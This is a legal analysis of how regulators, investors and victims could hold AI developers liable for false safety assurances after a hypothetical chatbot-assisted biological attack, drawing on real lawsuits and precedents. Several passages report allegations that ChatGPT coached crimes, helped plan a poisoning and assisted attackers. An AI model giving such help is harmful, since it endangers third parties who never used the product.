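Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General accuses the company of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe while disregarding experts' warnings. Florida also alleges that OpenAI's own documents had included warnings since at least 2023 that the model could coach people to commit crimes, according to University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026). If a company had similar documents about biology, a regulator could use them to show that the company knew its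 assurances were wrong.

Florida had opened a criminal investigation in April, accusing OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

Eight more states filed separate lawsuits on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They accuse OpenAI of endangering children and misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Stanciuc reported in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (2026) that OpenAI cited its parental controls and other protections for young users, and said no system is perfect. Meta had recently agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT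 hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

### Would customers care about a promise that protects strangers?

In the state cases about ChatGPT, many of the people harmed were using the product, but most victims of the imagined biological attack would never have used the chatbot the attacker used. B could also argue that nobody chooses a chatbot for its biological classifiers, and that a customer who wanted help with spreadsheets got what they paid for.

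The FTC would start by presuming that express claims and safety claims are material. B could try to rebut this with a survey showing that customers gave no thought to biosecurity. It could also argue that the presumption about safety claims makes most sense when the buyer is the person in danger.

But buyers sometimes care about harm to other people. In 2016 the FTC accused Volkswagen of deceiving customers by advertising "clean diesel" cars that secretly emitted illegal levels of pollution. Most of the people breathing that pollution had not bought the cars, yet low emissions were part of what Volkswagen was selling. Similarly, California's highest court held in 2011 that a buyer could sue over locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." even if the locks worked well, because some people care where a product comes from.

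Business customers would give a regulator better evidence. A university might refuse to buy a chatbot without biological safeguards, and its contract or emails could show that it had asked about them. Other customers might prefer the classifier off, such as a vaccine researcher whose harmless questions kept triggering it. That researcher would care whether the classifier was on, but would be unlikely to complain that B had left it off.

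Where the promise appeared also matters. If B had put it on the page where customers subscribe, a regulator could easily argue that it was part of the sale. A sentence deep in a system card is less clearly addressed to consumers. The FTC has built cases on privacy policies that few customers read, but those policies were written for customers. California's law may be easier to use here because the test is whether the public was likely to be deceived, and the state's complaint against OpenAI already treats the public and OpenAI's customers as separate audiences.

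A regulator would therefore have a reasonable chance of proving that the promise was material, especially if B had used it to win business customers. Success would be much less certain if B had mentioned the classifier only in a technical document.

### What "designed to limit" promises

Anthropic described its ASL-3 protections as "designed to limit the risk" that someone would misuse Claude to develop or obtain certain weapons. "Designed" describes what the measures are for, and "limit" implies that some risk remains, so a reasonable reader would not take this as a guarantee that no attack could happen.

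The phrase still implies that the measures exist and are in use, and a regulator can test both claims. Under a long-standing FTC policy, a company must also have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so the developer should have had evidence that its design would work. Suppose its own tests had shown the classifier blocking only 5 out of 100 dangerous requests. The developer could argue that it designed the classifier to limit risk and that blocking 5% did so to some degree, but most readers would have expected it to block far more.

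The FTC considers the overall impression a claim gives and does not generally let fine print correct a misleading headline. For example, if a sales page said "our chatbot cannot help anyone build a biological weapon", a caveat in a long technical report would be a poor defense.

### How the four developers would fare

Suppose B's subscription page said that classifiers screened every conversation about biology, but the classifiers were off on one product for 100 days. The statement was express, concerned safety and was false for anyone using that product. B's best defenses would be that the promise did not matter to customers or did not cover that product. If B lost to the FTC, it would probably get a 20-year order and pay little. Losing a California case could cost much more. If a court counted each of 100,000 Californian subscribers as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million,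 although judges can and do impose less.

The same page would have been true for Developer A. A regulator would need evidence beyond the attack itself, such as internal tests that contradicted A's claims about how well the safeguards worked, or proof that A knew of a serious weakness and left it out of a reassuring description. A should still expect a subpoena, because at first it would look the same as B to a regulator.

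Developer D's exposure depends on what it told existing customers when it weakened its promise. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading programs for children, of renting out customers' information after promising not to. The company had rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. A regulator would have a weaker case against D, because a customer who disliked the new policy could stop using the chatbot. But if D kept quoting the old promise in its sales material, it would be in much the same position as B.

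Developer C made no promise, so a deception claim against it would be difficult. The FTC faced a similar problem in 1984 with International Harvester, which had not adequately warned farmers that some of its tractors could spray out hot fuel. The agency decided that the company's silence was unfair but not deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Victims of a biological attack could not have avoided their injuries by choosing a different chatbot.

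The FTC has also brought unfairness claims to protect people who were not a company's customers. In 2009 a federal appeals court upheld its case against Accusearch, a website that sold people's telephone records without their consent. C could reply that Accusearch's business was selling the harmful material, while C sold a general-purpose chatbot that a criminal misused.

Recent FTC policy would help C make that argument. In December 2025, the agency set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews. It concluded that the possibility of misuse was not enough to make the service illegal. To distinguish C's case, the FTC would need evidence that serious harm was likely and that C could have prevented it at a reasonable cost.

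A state could also bring a nuisance claim against C, as California has done against OpenAI. C's silence would not be a defense, and if C ran the chatbot on its own computers, it could not argue that it lost control of the product after selling it. C could still argue that the attacker created the danger, and that one past attack is not a continuing condition for a court to remove. The state's claim would be stronger if C's chatbot was still giving other users the same kind of help.

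## Bringing a claim as an investor

A regulator can challenge a false assurance before anyone has lost anything. Investors who sue because they overpaid for their shares must show a loss, but the sums can be much larger because a big company can lose billions of dollars in value in a day. They would not have to prove that the model helped the attacker.

### Fraud and misleading registration statements

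Investors usually bring a fraud claim under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. They must show that the company made a false or misleading statement of material fact with scienter, meaning that it knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. They must also show that they relied on the statement when they bought or sold shares, and that it caused their loss. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it significantly changed the overall picture of the company.

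Scienter is often the hardest part. The complaint must set out facts that make fraud at least as convincing an explanation as an innocent one, and investors generally must do this before they can demand the company's internal documents. Reliance is easier to show for widely traded shares. Courts presume that public statements affect the market price, so a person who buys at that price has relied on them indirectly. Investors in a private company usually have to prove that they themselves relied on the statement.

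The other route is section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. A company must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, before selling shares to the public. If the statement was materially misleading when it took effect, buyers can sue without showing scienter and usually without showing reliance. An honest mistake does not excuse the company, though its directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably.

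To sue under Section 11, buyers must be able to trace their shares to the offering, which becomes difficult once insiders start selling other shares on the same market. Damages also cannot exceed the offering price. Suppose a company sold shares at $83, an investor bought one on the market for $111.50, and the share price had fallen to $75 when the investor sued. The investor would have lost $36.50 but could recover at most $8, the difference between the offering price and $75, and less if the company proved that something else had caused part of the fall.

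If Developer B switched off its classifier six months after listing, the description in its registration statement may have been true when the statement took effect. Investors would then have to prove fraud in something B said later.

### Which developers have public shareholders

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have had public shareholders for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of Grok, listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Anthropic followed on November 19, selling shares at $83 each and raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

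Nobody can yet bring a section 11 claim over OpenAI's draft S-1, because the company has not sold any shares under it. OpenAI submitted the draft confidentially in June without deciding when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

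Anthropic's S-1, which became public on October 26, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). Mills' *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026) puts that at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic told investors that it could suffer if bad actors caused damage, "or if our model guardrails or safeguards fail to prevent such misuse".

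After describing cyberattacks that criminals had already carried out with AI, Anthropic wrote that other kinds of misuse, "including in the domain of biology, could result in even greater harm", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

These warnings would help Anthropic defend itself but would also help investors show that its safeguards are material. Ortutay noted that the company courts business customers by emphasizing safety, so it could hardly argue that shareholders had no reason to care whether those safeguards worked.

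### The Cruise case

The most useful precedent involves self-driving cars. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) mostly owned. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian, stopped, and drove on, dragging them about 20 feet. GM's investors sued over what the two companies had said about the technology before the crash and what Cruise said about the crash afterwards.

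In March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar dismissed some of the investors' claims in *In re: General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (published on FindLaw) and let others proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the investors' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that anyone had committed fraud.

| Statement | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cars were "fully driverless" | Dismissed | Investors would have understood this to mean that nobody sat at the wheel, which was true |
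| They operated with "the human out of the loop" | Dismissed | The statement was plausibly false, but too little suggested that the executive who made it knew |
| They had "Level 4" autonomy | Proceeded against Cruise and two executives | The cars allegedly fell short of a published technical standard |
| They were "safer than a human driver" | Dismissed | The investors gave no comparable facts about human drivers |
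| Cruise's account of the crash | Proceeded against Cruise and its chief executive | It left out the dragging, which the chief executive knew about |

"Level 4" comes from a scale published by SAE, an engineering society. A Level 4 car must do all the driving within the conditions it was designed for and bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The investors alleged that Cruise's cars often stalled in traffic and that remote workers directed them 2–4% of the time. The judge could compare those allegations with Level 4's two requirements.

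The ruling on scienter would matter just as much to an AI developer. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, sat on Cruise's board and received regular updates about safety and technology. Judge Kumar held that this was not enough, because nothing showed that Barra had seen the facts that made "Level 4" false. The judge let claims proceed against Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its chief operating officer, both of whom allegedly received monthly figures on how often remote workers stepped in and briefings on the most serious safety risks.

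In February 2026 the judge dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers, which concerned statements by Cruise's executives about Cruise's readiness for business, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Executives Escape Investors’ Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026). Alphabet or SpaceX might use the same defense if a biological safeguard failed at its AI unit and only the unit's managers had known.

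### Whether "ASL-3" works like "Level 4"

In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), partners at the law firm Cooley, concluded from the ruling that a company that adopts a recognized technical term can expect courts to hold it to the definition. This lesson does not apply as neatly to AI safety, because SAE defined Level 4, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their own definitions of ASL-3 and High capability.

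The fact that a developer wrote its own safety standard probably would not be enough to defeat an investor's claim. In securities cases, courts consider how a reasonable investor would understand a statement, and an investor who reads "ASL-3" can find its meaning only in Anthropic's policy. Judge Kumar also relied on company-written definitions when they helped the defendants, accepting GM and Cruise's repeated explanation that "fully driverless" meant having no safety driver in the car. Investors can fairly argue that courts should also hold a company to its definitions when they hurt its case. It makes little difference that Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, since a company can misdescribe a voluntary practice as easily as a compulsory one.

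The more serious difficulty is that parts of the definition are imprecise. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it acknowledged that there "may be multiple ways to reasonably interpret" its robustness standard and that a precise target was hard to set. A court would therefore struggle to decide how many successful jailbreaks make an "ASL-3" claim false, though it could easily decide whether a classifier was running on a product that the company said had one. "ASL-3" would work like "Level 4" for the controls that the company described in detail, but much less well for the claim that those controls made the model robust.

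"High capability" raises a different problem because it describes how dangerous a model is. A company that applies the label is admitting a risk, so investors would rarely complain about it. They would complain if the company told them a model was below High when its own tests showed otherwise. The company could still argue that classifying a model involves judgment and that its executives sincerely believed the lower rating.

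### Massey Energy and Vale

Investors have sued over disasters that followed assurances of safety. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had told investors that safety was its first priority and that its rate of lost-time injuries was better than the industry average. Federal investigators later found that Massey had recorded some of the mine's hazards in internal production reports but not in the official safety records.

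Massey argued that its statements about safety were too general to support a fraud claim. In 2012 a federal judge let the investors' case proceed, and Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, later settled it for $265 million. The injury rates helped the investors because they could be checked, and because they made the talk about priorities harder to dismiss as empty.

Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, fared better on the securities charges in a criminal trial. After the explosion, Massey had told shareholders that it did not condone safety violations and strove to comply with the rules at all times. Prosecutors charged Blankenship over this statement. In 2015 a jury acquitted him of those charges but convicted him of conspiring to violate mine safety standards, and he received a year in prison. Prosecutors had to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard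 than investors face, but the statement was also hard to disprove because a company can strive to comply and still fail.

On January 25, 2019, a dam holding mining waste collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. The dam belonged to Vale, a mining company whose shares also trade in New York. Vale had told investors that it followed the "strictest international practices" and that 100% of its dams were certified as stable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued in 2022, alleging that Vale had deceived auditors to obtain stability certificates and had known for years that the dam fell short of international standards. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million without admitting or denying the allegations.

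That was about 1.4% of the more than $4 billion in market value that the SEC said Vale lost after the collapse. Vale's investors had also brought a class action, which survived an attempt to dismiss it in 2020.

A claim like the one about certificates could arise if an AI developer truthfully said that outside experts had approved its biological safeguards, but had withheld from them test results that would have changed their minds. The two mining cases are less useful for predicting how much investors might recover, because Massey and Vale ran the sites where people died, whereas a developer could blame a criminal for the attack and argue that its share price fell for that reason.

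### The developer's defenses

A developer could argue that phrases such as "we take biosecurity seriously" are puffery that nobody relies on. Courts often accept this defense, but it would not help Developer B if B had told investors that classifiers screened every conversation about biology. It fits Developer D's current policy better, because D says only that it will "seek to involve outside experts where practical". Developer A may not need the defense, because its specific statements were true.

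The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015), a section 11 case, that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. If B wrote in its registration statement that it believed the biological risk was very low, investors could argue that this implied someone had checked that the classifiers were on. A could point to its tests and reviews as the basis for its opinion.

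**Disclosed risk.** A developer sued by investors would cite a warning like Anthropic's that safeguards might fail. Such a warning would be a strong defense for A, whose investors knew that a determined attacker might get through. For B, the strength of the defense depends on what its managers knew. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet because the company had warned that privacy problems could occur without revealing that it had already found one in its Google+ social network. If B's managers knew that the classifier was off, a warning that it might someday fail would be misleading in the same way.

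Investors can also contest the quality of the warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argued that Anthropic's risk section, though long, played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. But a company that has already disclosed a specific failure can defend itself much better than one that has issued only general warnings. As The Next Web reported, Anthropic revealed on August 14, 2026 that its biological classifiers had not covered contractor chats. This was three months before it sold shares to the public, so buyers in the offering would struggle to claim that it had hidden the lapse.

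In a fraud case, investors must connect their loss to the truth coming out. Suppose B's shares trade at $100. They fall to $88 on news of the attack, and to $83 three weeks later when investigators reveal that the classifier was off. The investors' best claim is for the $5 drop after that revelation. They could also seek some of the earlier $12 drop by arguing that the attack was the risk B had concealed, but B would answer that its shares would have fallen even if every safeguard had been running.

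The share prices of other AI companies would help to settle this. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any developer's model could cause a public backlash and sweeping regulation. If competitors' shares also fell 8% on the day of the attack, B could attribute $8 of its $12 fall to fears about the whole industry. With 100 million affected shares, the final $5 would be worth $500 million and the disputed $12 another $1.2 billion.

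The same reasoning protects A, because its shares might fall just as far even if no falsehood came to light. Investors, like a regulator, would need evidence beyond the attack.

D could say that it made its 2024 promise sincerely and that the market knew about the change because D published it in 2026. This is a good defense unless D kept repeating the old promise to investors or was still advertising it after deciding to abandon it.

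B's strongest defense to a fraud claim may be that its managers believed everything was working. An engineer's knowledge of the setting might not be enough to defeat that defense, just as general updates were not enough in Barra's case. Monthly reports to the chief executive showing thousands of unread alerts would make B's case much more like Cruise. But if the false description was in B's registration statement, its managers' honest belief would not protect the company under section 11.

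### Reports required by AI laws as evidence

New AI laws will give investors more to compare with a company's public statements. Pao and colleagues concluded that mandatory incident reports may become a benchmark for judging those statements. In the Cruise case, the company told some regulators about the dragging but withheld the full video from others, and it gave the press an account in which the car simply stopped. The public learned the full story only after California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit. The judge had other strong evidence, including an internal investigation that found Vogt had insisted on approving every video and media statement.

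An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose B reported to California that its classifier had been off during the attacker's conversations, and told journalists the same day that its safeguards had "worked as designed". The report would show that the public statement was false and that someone at B knew it.

Routine reports could matter even without an incident. According to Pao and colleagues, Connecticut's recently enacted S.B. 5 requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymous internal reports about catastrophic risk. That could weaken the defense that worked for Barra, because if a summary described a disabled classifier, the people who sign the company's filings would have been told about that specific problem.

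A developer can also run into trouble if its transparency report describes a safeguard as covering one family of models while its chief executive tells investors that it covers all of them. The Cooley lawyers advise companies to watch for words such as "all" and "every", and to prefer plain language that courts are less likely to measure against a technical definition.

Investors may not see the most useful reports in time to draft their complaint. New York will require developers to send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but a court would normally let investors demand such documents only after their complaint had survived a motion to dismiss. To survive that motion, they would have to rely on whistleblowers, press reports and whatever the law makes public. The audit summaries that Illinois will require from 2028 could therefore help them more at the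 start of a case than a more detailed report that only a regulator can read.

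## Bringing a claim as a victim

Investors can often argue that the market relied on a developer's promise. The 31 injured people and nine bereaved families in the imagined attack would find it harder to claim reliance, because few of them would have heard of the developer's safety framework. Their main claim would be negligence, which does not depend on a promise. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would, and that this caused their harm. The rules vary by state, but California's matter especially because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

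### Duty and foreseeability

California law presumes that everyone must take reasonable care to avoid injuring others. But people ordinarily have no duty to protect others from someone else's crime unless they made the danger worse or had a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. In *Tarasoff* (1976), for example, California's highest court held that psychotherapists may have to protect someone a patient seriously threatens.

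A developer would say that it merely failed to stop a criminal. The victims would answer that its chatbot gave the attacker instructions, which is different from failing to act. They would have the better argument if the transcripts showed that the chatbot gave the attacker real help.

Classifying a model as dangerous makes foreseeability much easier to prove. When courts decide whether a duty exists, they ask whether a careful company would have expected this general kind of harm. The developer's published warning would show that the developer did expect it. If the developer classified the model only as a precaution, it could still say that it thought the harm unlikely.

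A court can refuse to recognize a duty of care even when the harm was foreseeable. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), California's highest court accepted that a careless employer could foreseeably cause a worker to bring COVID-19 home, but it declined to make employers liable to workers' families for those infections, partly because of the number of lawsuits that might follow. A developer could make the same argument against claims by people who caught a disease from the attacker's first victims.

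### What counts as reasonable care

Under a test Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose Developer B's missing classifier would have cost $2 million a year to run and would have cut the yearly chance of an attack causing $700 million in harm by one percentage point. The expected saving is $7 million a year, so B should have run it. If the classifier cut the chance by only a tenth of a point, the expected saving would be $700,000 a year, and B's decision not to run it would look reasonable on these figures.

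Nobody can estimate that probability well, so a jury would probably pay more attention to what the company itself thought necessary. Courts usually treat a company's internal rules as evidence of reasonable care, but not as the legal standard. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), for example, California's highest court allowed a jury to consider the police department's own driving rules in a case about a collision with a police car.

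*Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002) limits how a victim can use a company's own safety rules. After a customer slipped on a puddle, the trial judge told the jury that the store's manual tended to show what the company recognized as ordinary care. Indiana's highest court overturned the verdict because a company may ask more of itself than the law does, and courts should not discourage this. B could likewise argue that its classifier went beyond ordinary care, but that would be hard to believe if B had written that nobody should release such a capable model without one.

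Developer A could show the jury that it followed its declared safeguards. This would be strong evidence of care, but the victims could still argue that the safeguards were too weak for the danger A had described. Matching its competitors' safeguards would not fully protect A either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, although most of the industry did without them.

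SB 53 might give a company's promises more force. California courts presume negligence when a defendant breaks a law designed to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. If B failed to comply with its framework, the victims could argue that it broke such a law, which would come close to making B's promise the legal standard. B would reply that SB 53 is mainly about disclosure and that legislators left enforcement to the attorney general.

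### Whether the carelessness caused the harm

The victims must show that the attack would probably not have happened if the developer had been careful. General research on uplift cannot prove this about one attacker, so the victims would need the attacker's conversations and notes. They would also have to connect the harm to the specific failure, for example by showing that the classifier B lacked would probably have stopped the attacker.

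A developer might also argue that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answers. This argument has some force because the usual test is whether the harm would have happened anyway. Courts relax the test when two causes both contributed and either would have been enough alone, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. This would help the victims if the attacker had used both chatbots and each had supplied the missing step, but not if the attacker had never used the rival's chatbot. Even then, a jury could dismiss the developer's argument as guesswork unless there was good evidence that the attacker would have switched and that the rival's chatbot would have answered.

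### The attacker's crime as a defense

A deliberate crime by someone else can break the legal connection between a company's carelessness and the harm. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, the crime does not break that connection if its likelihood is part of what made the company's conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's door unlocked can still be liable for a burglary.

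Makers of ordinary products have used the defense successfully. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected a claim by victims of the Oklahoma City bombing against companies they accused of supplying the fertilizer in the bomb. The court reasoned that few people could make such a bomb, so the companies had no reason to expect the crime. This argument would be much weaker for a developer that had classified its model as High capability, because that label concerns a model's ability to help novices.

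The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center is a closer parallel to a declared risk. In 1985, a security office within the Port Authority, which ran the building, warned that the public parking garage was vulnerable to a car bomb. The Port Authority kept the garage open to the public, and the bombers parked there. In 2005, a jury assigned 68% of the fault to the Port Authority and 32% to the bombers. New York's highest court threw out the verdict in 2011 because the Port Authority had governmental immunity, which a private developer would not have.

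The defense could still work for a developer whose model gave only incidental help. If the attacker had used the chatbot to improve their English and book a van, the attack would not have resulted from the danger the biological safeguards were meant to control.

### Promises to protect other people

Two rules in the *Restatement* can make a company liable because of an assurance it gave. Section 324A concerns a company that undertakes to provide a service to someone and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect other people. If it performs the service carelessly, an injured outsider can sue in any of three situations:

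- the carelessness increased the risk of harm
- the company had taken over a duty that its customer owed to the outsider
- the harm happened because the customer or the outsider relied on the company.

The victims might say that B undertook to screen conversations about biology and did it badly. B would answer that switching off a voluntary protection only returned the risk to what it would have been without one. California's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Paz v. State of California* (2000), where a collision occurred at an intersection after a delay in installing a traffic signal. The court reasoned that the delay had not made the intersection more dangerous than it already was.

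B's case differs if it released the model only because it had safeguards. Without the undertaking, the attacker would have had no model to use, so the victims could fairly argue that the broken undertaking left them in more danger. If B's framework made safeguards a condition of release, they could use it to prove this. B would also insist on the exact scope of its undertaking. If it promised only to block help with known catastrophic weapons, it did not undertake to stop every poisoning.

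Under Section 311, a company is liable if it carelessly gives someone false information, that person reasonably acts on it, and the action physically injures them or others whom the company should have expected to be in danger. Unlike fraud, this claim does not require proof that the company knew the information was false.

*Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969) applied this kind of liability to a seal of approval. A woman bought shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal, slipped on a vinyl floor and sued the magazine's publisher. She alleged that the publisher had not tested the shoes, or had tested them carelessly. A California appeals court let her negligent misrepresentation claim proceed because the publisher had encouraged people to rely on the seal. An outside assessor that approved a developer's safeguards without checking them properly could face a similar claim. But the shopper had relied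 on the seal herself, and most victims of a biological attack could not claim to have relied on a safety framework.

*Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997) offers a way around this problem. Officials at several school districts wrote glowing references for a former employee despite allegedly knowing of sexual misconduct complaints against him. Another district hired him as a vice principal, and a 13-year-old student accused him of molesting her. Although she had never seen the references, California's highest court let her misrepresentation claims proceed because the new employer had allegedly relied on the references and the danger to students was foreseeable.

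An AI case can work in the same way only if someone other than the victims acted on the developer's assurance. Suppose B told a university that its classifiers screened every conversation about biology, and the university therefore gave 40,000 students access to the chatbot. One of those students became the attacker. The victims could rely on the university's decision, provided they could show that without B's assurance the university would have chosen a different product or added its own filter, and that doing so would probably have stopped the attack.

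If the attacker had bought a subscription, the victims would have trouble identifying anyone whose reliance led to the attack. They might argue that legislators or the public had trusted Developer B and so had not demanded stricter rules, but a court would probably find that too speculative. *Randi W.* also somewhat helps Developer C's defense, because the court objected to misleading half-truths and said that a former employer could avoid this liability by writing a reference that made no claims about the person's character.

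### Product liability

Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, and bystanders can sue. In California, once victims show that a product's design caused their injuries, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Published safeguards would help the victims by showing that a safer design was possible, and the victims could use competitors' declarations against Developer C. A claim that C failed to warn users would be less useful, since a warning would not have deterred the attacker.

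Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a book about mushrooms whose readers had become seriously ill, because product liability law did not cover the book's ideas. A chatbot's filters and account controls look more like product features than a book's ideas do. Courts may answer the question more fully in twelve cases about psychological harm that a California court coordinated in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026).

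### How current lawsuits make these arguments

*Gates v. OpenAI* concerns an alleged plot to poison a man with prescription drugs, not a pathogen. James Gates, of North Carolina, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in November 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan the poisoning over several months and conceal it, according to KNST AM 790's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). Prosecutors had dropped attempted murder and food contamination charges against her in April for lack of evidence. OpenAI said that safety was a top priority and that it had banned the user and cooperated with the police.

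The dropped charges do not prevent a civil case, in which Gates has to prove only that his account is more likely than not. But prosecutors dropped the charges partly because physical evidence and medical records were missing, and those gaps could also make it hard to prove in a civil case that anyone poisoned him. Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) reported that the suit lists nine causes of action. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reported that it accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety. That argument is about how OpenAI designed its product, so Gates could make it without having relied on a promise.

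Other cases concern users OpenAI had already flagged. The February 2026 attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured 27, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The attacker was the user who had opened a second ChatGPT account after a ban. Victims and families accuse OpenAI of negligence for not telling the police about the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. British Columbia filed its own suit in September, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who wanted to contact the police. To support this allegation, the province cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

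If the province can prove that allegation, it will be more damaging than a general warning in a safety framework, because it would show that the company knew about this particular user. In a separate case over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarizes the filing).

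OpenAI also wants the Tumbler Ridge cases heard in British Columbia. According to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, the company argues that courts there are better placed to decide questions of local law and policy, and that most of the witnesses and records are there. A biological attack outside the United States could lead to the same dispute, and the victims might face different rules on duty and damages.

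On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. She found that OpenAI had not given compelling reasons for secrecy, but she allowed the redactions the plaintiffs had requested, which cover any operational guidance on weapons (Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). The order did not decide whether OpenAI was negligent. In a biological case, a court could similarly let the families' experts read the full conversations while the public sees only part of them.

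OpenAI has since promised better detection of repeat offenders and procedures for referring threats to the police. Courts generally do not let plaintiffs use improvements made after an injury to prove that a company was careless before it. Plaintiffs could still use the new promises as evidence in a case about a later attack.

In another suit, a woman using the name Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged her stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated it. A human reviewer allegedly decided the next day that this was a mistake, and OpenAI restored the account. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), filed on her behalf, adds that OpenAI had never publicly disclosed this classifier. One of her claims is negligent entrustment, which means letting someone use a dangerous thing despite having reason to know they will misuse it. A developer that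 declares nothing could face the same claim, since its internal alerts can prove what it knew.

Doe also says she reported the man to OpenAI, which promised "appropriate action" and then did nothing. Unlike most victims of a biological attack, she can cite an assurance the company gave her directly. In April, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was an emergency measure, not a finding that OpenAI was liable.

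A Connecticut case shows the usual position of an outsider more clearly. A man killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported that Adams's estate describes her as someone who "never used ChatGPT" and could not protect herself from a danger she could not see. These facts make a claim based on her own reliance almost impossible, but they help explain why the company should have protected her.

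The son's estate sued separately, and in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to put that case on hold. He noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risk the company knew about, and that the risk of suicide may differ from the risk of violence toward others (Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). By the same reasoning, evidence that a developer knew its model could write malware would do little to show that it knew of a biological risk, but a High capability classification in biology would be directly relevant.

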